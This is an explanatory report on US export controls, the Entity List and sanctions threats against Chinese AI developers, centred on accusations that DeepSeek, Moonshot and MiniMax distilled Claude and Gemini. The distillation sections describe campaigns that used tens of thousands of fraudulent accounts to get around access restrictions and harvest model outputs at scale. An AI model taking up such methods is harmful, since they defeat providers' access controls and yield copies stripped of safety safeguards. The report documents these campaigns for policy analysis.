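# US sanctions and export controls on Chinese AI developers: the legal tools and their effect on AI safety talks

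## What are Chinese AI developers accused of?

US officials and companies accuse several Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) developers of copying American models without permission, and of training their own on chips that US rules deny them. The United States and China have the world's two strongest AI industries, and Washington has tried for years to slow China's by limiting its supply of advanced chips. It does this through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to particular users. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 that put the American share of high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent and China's at 14. Chinese models have still come close to American ones, and US officials and companies attribute part of that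 progress to the alleged misconduct.

Both charges could lead to punishment under US law, which lets the government cut a foreign company off from American technology or freeze its assets, and in some cases prosecute its staff. When officials raised the possibility of sanctions in July 2026, analysts quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) feared this could harm the AI safety talks that the US and Chinese governments had planned for September.

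Three Chinese companies appear repeatedly in the accusations: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, unsettled US markets in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that reportedly cost roughly $6 million to train, a fraction of what American laboratories spend. Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. TechInformed counted models from all three companies among the top 15 on one performance leaderboard in February 2026. The corporate accusers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. The government's main accuser has been Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

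### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A developer picks a field, such as programming, gives the teacher many problems from it, and keeps the answers. The developer then trains the student on these problem-answer pairs, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Each pass adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the teacher's answer a little more probable as a response to that problem. After enough pairs, the student handles new problems of the same kind roughly as the teacher would.

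Answers that show the working are more useful than bare results because the student can learn the steps. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task, and the developer then uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. Either way, the developer never obtains the teacher's parameters and doesn't need to break into a server. The student picks up only some of the teacher's behaviour. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that the student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, such as those against helping with bioweapons.

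Whether distillation is proper depends on whether the model's owner permits it. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones for customers, and Google Cloud sells distillation as a service. But Google's terms of service forbid unlicensed distillation from Gemini. Anthropic says the Chinese campaigns broke its terms, and it offers no commercial access to Claude in China.

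US officials also emphasize scale and concealment. In July 2026, Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology is unacceptable (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*). "Unauthorised distillation" means distilling a model at scale when its owner forbids it. It is a more neutral term than "industrial-scale" or "adversarial" distillation, which officials use. Officials also call the practice theft, but whether it is theft under US law is unsettled.

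### The disclosures of February 2026

Suspicions of distillation predate the figures. Soon after R1 appeared, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). A year later, three American companies made public accusations within two weeks of one another.

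In a memo to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026, citing Bloomberg). OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways" (also quoted in The News). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

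Google published its findings the same day. It described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English, and said its systems had recognised the attempt in real time. Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world. It did not connect any Chinese laboratory with the activity, though later accounts have tended to omit this. Mahmood's written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026 lists Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms, and the footnote cites this report first.

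Anthropic's disclosure on 23 February was the most specific. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it gave separate figures for each developer.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts were after | Anthropic's grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Account data that led to specific researchers |
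| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by autonomous agents, tool use | Account and infrastructure data, with timing that matched the company's product plans |

By these numbers, MiniMax accounts for roughly four-fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for less than one per cent. The best evidence of purpose is that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers sometimes switch to a new model quickly too, but they don't usually do it in a coordinated block across accounts with false details.

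Outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's accusations because it published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records. Anthropic could see its own traffic, and it said that it had "high confidence" in each attribution and that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their platforms. But it competes with the companies it named, and it used the same post to argue for keeping chip controls. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) raised a similar concern about Google, whose self-assessment cast the company as "the victim and the hero", and called the label of theft "somewhat loaded". None of the three Chinese laboratories had replied publicly to Anthropic when TechInformed published its report.

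The figure of sixteen million exchanges measures how much somebody asked, but doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. Just Security, which supports sanctions on all three companies, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign. The traffic is also hard to find. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

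### The case against Moonshot

In April 2026 Kratsios turned the companies' complaints into government policy with a memo. He accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns and promised to find ways to punish them. The July accusation was more specific and concerned one company and one model.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the middle of that month. It is an open-weight model, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is among the largest models that any Chinese company has released. It immediately topped a ranking for front-end programming, ahead of the closed American models. On 22 July, Kratsios alleged on X that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes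 him as saying that the company ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models.

In the same post, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers equipped with the GB300 and using other GB300s in Thailand. The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from sale to Chinese firms. *White House* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that Moonshot used the chips "likely to train its AI models". *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) says the company got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls, so Beijing may also have had reasons to be displeased. In February, a senior US official had already said that Washington believed DeepSeek's latest model was made using smuggled Blackwell chips.

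Other officials followed within hours. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" where Chinese firms' covert distillation crosses into theft. Nobody may send items covered by US export rules to foreign parties on the Entity List without a licence. The Commerce Department was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had gained illegal access to American chips, as part of a wider inquiry into computing abroad.

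The evidence for these claims varies. Anthropic measured 3.4 million exchanges that it attributed to Moonshot, but it reported them in February, months before Fable 5 came out, so they concern older versions of Claude. Officials asserted that Fable's outputs went into K3, but Chow (2026) pointed out at the time, in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, that Kratsios presented no evidence for it. The claim about the servers is more concrete, since it names a product and a country, but it too came in a post, without documents. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's.

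The blogger ignacyr reports that people gave different models the same prompts and found the answers similar, and considers it plausible but unconfirmed that K3 learned from Claude's data. Similar answers are weak evidence, because the open web now contains a lot of text written by Claude and any developer may have trained on some of it. A joint British and American government evaluation, published the day after Kratsios's post, found K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models at cyber tasks. This is slight evidence against wholesale copying of Fable, but not against copying in one field, such as coding.

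Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Anthropic made another accusation in September 2026. The company said Chinese laboratories had sent their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own, exposing sensitive military and government data. Passing off another company's service would be a different wrong from distillation, and the claim again depends on Anthropic's account of its own traffic.

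### What the accused and their defenders reply

Moonshot's spokespeople did not answer reporters' questions about the White House accusation, but an employee, Randy Xian, mocked it. Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so, he said, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, collected this reply and those of outside researchers who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". ignacyr instead counts 37 days between the two releases. Either interval is very short for training a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but Moonshot could still have gathered answers from Fable and used them in a late round of fine-tuning, which takes far less time.

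Moonshot also defends itself by pointing to its engineering. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, the head of its enterprise business, denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy on 21 July, the day before Kratsios's post. Huang credited an original architecture, including a less computationally demanding way for the model to relate distant parts of a long text and a better way to pass information between its layers. Moonshot says such changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. The state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) also defended K3 in *正听* (2026), comparing distillation to copying homework, which does not earn top marks. It cited the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote that Chinese companies are as good at building large models as the leading American ones. Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked K3 for undermining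 the commercial returns of frontier developers, but he also accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

This is a good answer to the charge that K3 is a mere copy, but not a full answer to the charge that Moonshot used Claude's outputs without permission. A company can design an original network architecture and still use distillation, which means training the network on another model's outputs.

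On 27 July, China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called the American approach "AI hegemony" (Zhong and Zhang, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026). It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying, "Many US AI companies have distilled Chinese models" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms*, 2026). Neither article names any of these companies. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, did acknowledge in the spring of 2026 that it had based its latest product on a Moonshot model. But Moonshot had published that model for others to build on, which Anthropic had not done with Claude.

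Some of the resistance comes from US companies. The ministry could point to nearly 200 US start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed with the White House, and Stan summarises his position as embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it. That position also serves Nvidia's interests, since it sells chips to whoever builds models.

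Critics accuse American laboratories of hypocrisy. The laboratories trained their models on text scraped from the internet, often against the wishes of the people who wrote it and perhaps in breach of the websites' terms, and they are still fighting copyright suits over it. When Anthropic published its figures in February, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Several researchers in Shen's report added that a model's output carries no copyright, which makes it odd to call its use theft of intellectual property.

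Just Security gives the fullest counter-reply. It argues that scraping public pages differs from opening tens of thousands of accounts under false pretences to get around a ban. An author wronged by OpenAI or Anthropic can sue in an American court, whereas Chinese laboratories have so far faced no meaningful legal consequences. The government's interest also doesn't depend on whether the American companies are innocent, because it wants to keep American capabilities out of the Chinese military, which has signed dozens of procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

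The point about false accounts seems sound if Anthropic's figures are right. The security argument is the one that would justify government action, but making it means dropping the language of theft that Kratsios and Helberg used, and proving that distillation gave those military systems abilities they would otherwise have lacked.

### Who in Washington can act

Kratsios's office advises the president and has no power to impose penalties. The Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues licences and keeps the Entity List. The Treasury imposes financial sanctions through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which can freeze a company's property under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with it. The State Department can impose its own sanctions under some laws, is consulted on many others, and handles the diplomacy that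 follows. The Justice Department could in principle bring charges over trade secrets or unauthorised access to computers, though defendants in China are mostly beyond its reach. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, which affects government purchasing. The Treasury could therefore impose the sanctions Bessent warned of itself, but the Entity List designation he also mentioned would have to come through Commerce.

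## How does the Entity List work?

The Entity List covers foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals. Suppliers are mainly responsible for getting a licence before sending them restricted items, and can face civil or criminal penalties if they ship without one. A listed company keeps control of its assets and can still sell its own products, including to Americans.

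BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A rule issued by BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing, and the US government can now list a company for any activity it considers contrary to its national security or foreign policy interests.

### The law and the standard of proof

The legal authority for the Entity List comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed in August 2018 as part of a defence bill. The act lets the government regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The government can also keep a list of foreign persons it has determined to be a threat and restrict what they can receive. BIS can list them through a final rule, without advance notice or public comment, according to the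 January 2025 listing notice in the Federal Register (2025).

BIS uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it enforces. Many of these rules depend on what an item is and which country it is going to, but those in Part 744 depend on who will receive the item and what they will do with it. The Entity List is a supplement to Part 744.

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* sets the test for a listing. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This is a far lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The party need not have broken any law, and BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) add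 that its conduct need not have involved American goods.

The regulation gives five examples of conduct that can qualify an entity for listing, including supporting terrorism, obstructing BIS's inspections, and engaging in conduct that risks violating the EAR. Moonshot's alleged use of banned chips would fit the last of these. Copying a model is not among the examples, so a listing for unauthorised distillation would have to rest on the general test. The regulation allows this because its examples are only illustrative.

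The government would therefore not have to settle whether distillation is theft. Just Security argues that the documented record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appears to meet the standard for listing. That is probably right, but largely because the standard is low, so a listing is weak evidence that the accusation behind it is true.

### From proposal to publication

An interagency body called the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. It consists of representatives of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury joining where appropriate, and Commerce chairs it. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out its procedure:

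1. Any member agency can propose a listing by sending it to the chair, who circulates it to the others.
2. The committee votes within 30 days, unless its members unanimously agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company.
3. An agency that dislikes the result can appeal to a more senior interagency committee, then to a review board, and finally to the president. A case also moves up if the committee fails to reach a majority in time.
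4. BIS drafts the new entry and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The company has no right to a hearing before the vote, and it may first learn of the case from the published notice.

A final decision counts as clearance by all the member agencies, so the entry needs no further interagency review. But the entry restricts nothing until BIS publishes it, and the White House can hold up publication. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the committee had approved listings for DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration had not gone ahead with them.

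BIS can also notify individual exporters, without publishing anything, that shipments to a named party now need a licence. These notices, called "is informed" letters, bind only the exporters who receive them.

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the executive branch to identify foreign entities that extract American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the head of BIS and the End-User Review Committee would then have to decide by majority vote whether those entities, and certain majority-owned affiliates, belong on the Entity List.

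Each published entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will judge licence applications. Some entries cover only certain items, but many cover everything subject to the EAR and carry a presumption of denial, meaning BIS refuses applications unless there is a strong reason to grant them. The exceptions that let exporters ship some goods without a licence are almost never available when the buyer is listed.

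### Getting off the list

A listed company can ask the committee to remove or change its entry by sending a written request with supporting documents. BIS estimates that an electronic request takes about 15 hours to prepare. The committee has 30 days to review the request, although BIS's checks beforehand can add time. All restrictions stay in place throughout the process.

Removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single agency can block it unless another agency escalates the matter. A listed company cannot appeal the decision through the EAR's ordinary procedure. In principle, the company must show that it has stopped the conduct that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that it no longer poses a significant risk. This is difficult when the published reason is a single sentence, because the company may not know which contracts or projects the committee had in mind.

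Diplomacy can matter as much as an entity's conduct in decisions to remove it from the list. The notice that listed Zhipu in January 2025 also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, citing the benefits of closer energy cooperation between the United States and India. Removal can be quick when the government wants it. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that a Chinese entity had come off the list in a case involving Arrow Electronics, an American components distributor, and that Arrow had won BIS's approval to resume normal business ten days after taking action.

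### What "subject to the EAR" covers

A listing restricts only items that are "subject to the EAR", which include almost everything physically in the United States and American-made goods anywhere in the world. A Singaporean dealer therefore needs a licence to sell American network switches from a Singapore warehouse to a listed Chinese company. Foreign-made goods are also covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, which is 25 per cent for most destinations. Most published information and software falls outside the EAR.

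The foreign direct product rule extends US control to some goods that contain no American parts. It covers a foreign-made item if two conditions hold. The item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. It must also be going to a destination or buyer that the rule specifies.

A Taiwanese factory, for example, makes Nvidia's advanced processors using American designs and some American machinery, so the processors meet the first condition. One version of the rule covers advanced computing chips bound for China, whoever the buyer is, so processors sent there also meet the second. BIS can therefore require a licence for a chip that has never been in the United States. A competitor's chip can fall under the rule in the same way, because chip factories around the world depend on American tools and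 design software.

Some versions of the rule apply only to particular companies, which BIS marks with a numbered footnote on the Entity List. Footnote 1 is for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, and its affiliates. Footnote 4 is for companies associated with advanced computing and supercomputers. BIS (2024) created further direct product rules for chip-making equipment in December, including a version for companies with footnote 5. A footnote makes a listing considerably stronger because it extends the restrictions to foreign-made goods that the company could otherwise buy freely.

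The rule can even apply to chips that Chinese companies make for the Chinese market. *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), by the American law firm Covington, reports BIS's conclusion that Huawei's Ascend AI chips were probably designed and made with American software, technology or equipment, and so probably required a licence. If the chips were made without one, they violate US law, and the EAR forbids anyone who knows of the violation to deal in them. Covington argues that BIS's public notice makes it hard for a company to claim it did not know. On this reading, a Chinese laboratory that avoids Nvidia and trains on Ascend chips could still break American rules, although Washington has few ways to enforce them inside China.

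### The listing of Zhipu

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, develops the GLM family of models and has close ties to Tsinghua University. BIS listed it and nine related companies on 16 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The only reason BIS gave in its notice was that all ten advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It did not name any military customer or project. BIS required a licence for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Goods already on their way to port could still go through if they left before 18 February.

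Zhipu said that it "strongly opposes" the decision and that the decision had no factual basis, according to Cash (2025), *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*. It also said publicly that the listing would not substantially affect its business. Zhipu had an obvious reason to reassure its customers and investors, but the claim was plausible at the time because earlier rules had already limited its access to the most advanced American AI chips (Bloomberg, 2025).

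The new restriction mainly affected items below that level. Before the listing, an American supplier could usually send Zhipu an office computer, a network switch or a less powerful processor without a licence. Afterwards, it needed a licence for even the most ordinary products. It also needed one for American software that was not public and for technical know-how, which a supplier can "export" by email or in conversation. The table applies BIS's general guidance on listed companies to Zhipu.

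| Dealing with Zhipu | Does the listing require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Sending it American chips, servers or office computers | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Sending it unpublished American software or technical know-how | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Using it as a purchasing or forwarding agent for American goods | Yes, even if the goods are for someone else |
| Buying its products or paying for access to its models | No |
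| Downloading and running its published models | No |
| Making bank transfers to it or investing in it | No, unless the money finances an illegal shipment |
| Joint research whose results the partners are free to publish | Generally no, but some of the inputs may need one |

Zhipu's listing put it at a greater disadvantage from January 2026, when the US relaxed its general policy on two fairly advanced processors, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It began to consider sales to Chinese commercial buyers case by case instead of presuming denial. Just Security notes that an Entity List entry with a presumption of denial would override the relaxed policy for the companies it names. Zhipu could therefore expect to be refused a licence to buy H200s that an unlisted competitor might get.

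The listing did not restrict Zhipu's sales. Zhipu could still offer access to its models in Europe, Asia or the United States, because BIS has no jurisdiction over imports and does not prohibit purchases from listed companies. It could also keep publishing model weights, because a US developer who downloads GLM is receiving software from Zhipu, and the Entity List restricts only what is sent to Zhipu.

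An American user who pastes an employer's unpublished engineering data into a prompt on Zhipu's hosted service sends that data to Zhipu's servers, which could count as exporting technology to a listed company. Running the published weights on one's own computer avoids this problem because no data goes to Zhipu.

Zhipu could also lawfully raise money while on the Entity List. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*, eight days short of a year after it was added to the list. The offering raised about HK$4.35 billion (roughly US$560 million), and Conventus Law described it as the world's first stock-market flotation of a large AI model developer. Eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before the public sale, put in more than two-thirds of the total. Linklaters, an international law firm, advised Zhipu on Hong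 Kong and US law. Zhipu still needed a licence to spend the proceeds on American hardware.

The listing may still have deterred business with Zhipu that the rules allowed. BIS treats every transaction with a listed company as a "red flag" and advises Americans to proceed with caution. A cautious bank or supplier may decide the checks are not worth the trouble, and such decisions rarely become public. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* predicts that listing Chinese laboratories will create meaningful screening work for American cloud providers and for platforms that host models.

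### What a listing cannot reach

Listing a laboratory does little about models it has already published. Americans may keep using them, and so may other Chinese developers, who can study the weights and build on them. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which argues that abilities extracted from American models spread among Chinese laboratories in this way. Controls that name particular companies cannot easily stop this. If DeepSeek or Moonshot has gained something from distillation, a listing would punish the company without recovering what it gained.

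Remote access to computing power is another gap. A company can use chips in a foreign data centre over a network without importing them, and Just Security counts this among the channels that a listing alone cannot cover. In November, BIS (2026) announced a separate rule on such access.

The list also applies to each legal entity separately. A listed company's restrictions cover its branch offices, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries unless BIS lists them too. This explains why BIS listed ten Zhipu companies instead of one. An eleventh, founded the next month, would have started out unrestricted. Just Security cites findings by Kharon, a risk intelligence company, that listed Chinese technology firms have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing to continue the restricted activities.

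An unlisted subsidiary that acts as a front or purchasing agent for its listed parent is still probably breaking the law, and so is a supplier who knowingly takes part. But BIS has to discover and prove the arrangement, whereas a shipment to a listed company is a violation whatever the buyer's role.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent. The rule counts direct and indirect ownership and adds together the stakes of all listed owners. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) compares it with the Treasury's long-standing 50 Percent Rule, which extends blocking sanctions in the same way.

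Suppose Alpha and Beta are both on the Entity List and hold shares in four companies that are not. Investors with no connection to the list own the remaining shares.

| Unlisted company | Owners that count | Total that counts | Restricted under the Affiliates Rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | Alpha 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Company 2 | Company 1 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Company 3 | Alpha 30%, Beta 25% | 55% | Yes |
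| Company 4 | Alpha 40% | 40% | No |

Company 2 is restricted even though Alpha's economic interest in it is only 30 per cent (60 per cent of 50 per cent). Company 1 is itself restricted because Alpha owns more than half of it, so its whole 50 per cent stake in Company 2 counts. Without the Affiliates Rule, suppliers could sell to all four companies on the same terms as to any other unlisted buyer, as long as none of the companies was acting for Alpha or Beta.

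The rule shifts a lot of work from the government to exporters. Previously, a supplier could search for a buyer's name in the government's combined screening list. *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that BIS says this search is no longer enough and advises exporters to screen separately for affiliates. Exporters have to find out who owns the buyer, and who owns those owners, from records that may be incomplete or out of date. Affiliates can ask the committee to exclude them from their owner's entry.

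The 50% Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) described the extension as giving the truce more time.

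Beijing made a matching move with its own "unreliable entity list". In April 2025 it added 11 American entities to the list, barring them from trade with China and from new investment there. It had suspended measures against certain American firms on the list, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported a further two-month suspension from 10 November. The commerce ministry said this carried out an understanding from the eighth round of US-China trade talks.

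The Affiliates Rule was still suspended in early December 2026. Zhipu and the nine related companies remain restricted because BIS listed each by name, but the restrictions do not extend to subsidiaries it has not named. The rule will take effect again in January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again or changes the text.

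## How do export controls reach chips in overseas data centres?

Until November 2026, US export rules mainly concerned where advanced chips went and who received them, so Chinese developers could often rent computing time on chips they could not buy. For example, a Malaysian company could install Nvidia processors near Kuala Lumpur and sell computing time to a laboratory in Beijing. The laboratory would send its code and data over a network and receive a trained model in return, without owning a chip or bringing one into China.

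In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS decided that providing cloud computing capacity was not an export and fell outside the EAR. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The opinions mattered far more from October 2022, when the United States began restricting China's access to AI chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the hardware.

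The rules drew a rather arbitrary line between buying and renting chips. A company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China needs a licence to buy advanced chips, even through a subsidiary outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, and that Chinese firms may have bought Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month lapse in enforcement. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap. But the same subsidiary could usually rent Blackwell chips lawfully from an independent company in the same country. The main exception, which BIS spelled out in May 2025, was that a supplier might need a licence if it knew the customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

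On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as a response to a perceived "cloud loophole". The bill still needed the Senate's approval, though Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats as supporters of the Senate version. BIS instead issued its November rule under the existing Export Control Reform Act.

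### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies immediately, while the public can still comment on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) because an executive order told agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

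BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The main provision, § 744.24, leaves the 2009 opinion largely in place and controls the chip instead of the rental. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced AI chip if it has "knowledge" that three things are true:

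- the chip will go into a data centre outside the United States, in any country;
- the data centre will provide a "significant volume of computing power", directly or indirectly, to or for a particular kind of customer; and
- that customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo.

BIS's list of embargoed countries, Country Group D:5, has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. It reviews licence applications case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of denial that many companies on the Entity List face.

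Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. BIS can infer this awareness when a supplier consciously disregards the facts or avoids learning them. BIS also requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including a check for direct or indirect ownership or control from the embargoed countries.

The licensing obligation continues after the chips arrive. A data centre in Jakarta might buy processors to serve Indonesian banks and, two years later, sign up a Chinese AI developer. If the new service is large enough, the holder of the chips needs a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that suppliers cannot rely on the usual allowance for small amounts of American content,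 so an American chip is still covered when it is inside a foreign-made server.

BIS gave data centres that already served Chinese customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that keep serving these customers without one will "face future export restrictions". This is weaker than an outright ban, perhaps because an existing service involves no new shipment and BIS had long held that the service alone was not an export. The threat may still work, since a data centre that cannot buy new chips soon falls behind its competitors. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, so operators may have to worry about past rentals too.

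BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting chips in Singapore to recommend products to its customers, but the company renting them out may need a licence if the retailer also wants to train a large language model there.

Section 744.24 does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is never exported. But the House bill would cover some foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

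### How many chips reach the limit?

BIS set the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. It introduced TPP in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is how many binary digits are in each number the chip processes. Multiplying by it stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

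Take Nvidia's H100, in the version for large servers. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but this assumes that the chip can skip half the calculations, and BIS counts the speed without such skipping. Half of 3,958 is 1,979. Nvidia already counts each multiplication and addition separately, so there is no need to double the figure:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

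12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre could therefore provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without crossing the threshold. The limit is lower for newer chips. By the same method, each Blackwell processor in a GB300 server comes to about 60,000 TPP, so about 200 of them would reach the threshold. Nvidia sells these processors in racks of 72, so three racks would exceed it.

A cluster just under the limit can still fine-tune models, serve a modest number of users and even train a model that was impressive in early 2025. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million hours of processor time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data with other chips more slowly. At that rate, 757 H100s could repeat the run in about five months. The limit is a much greater obstacle to training a model on the scale of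 Kimi K3.

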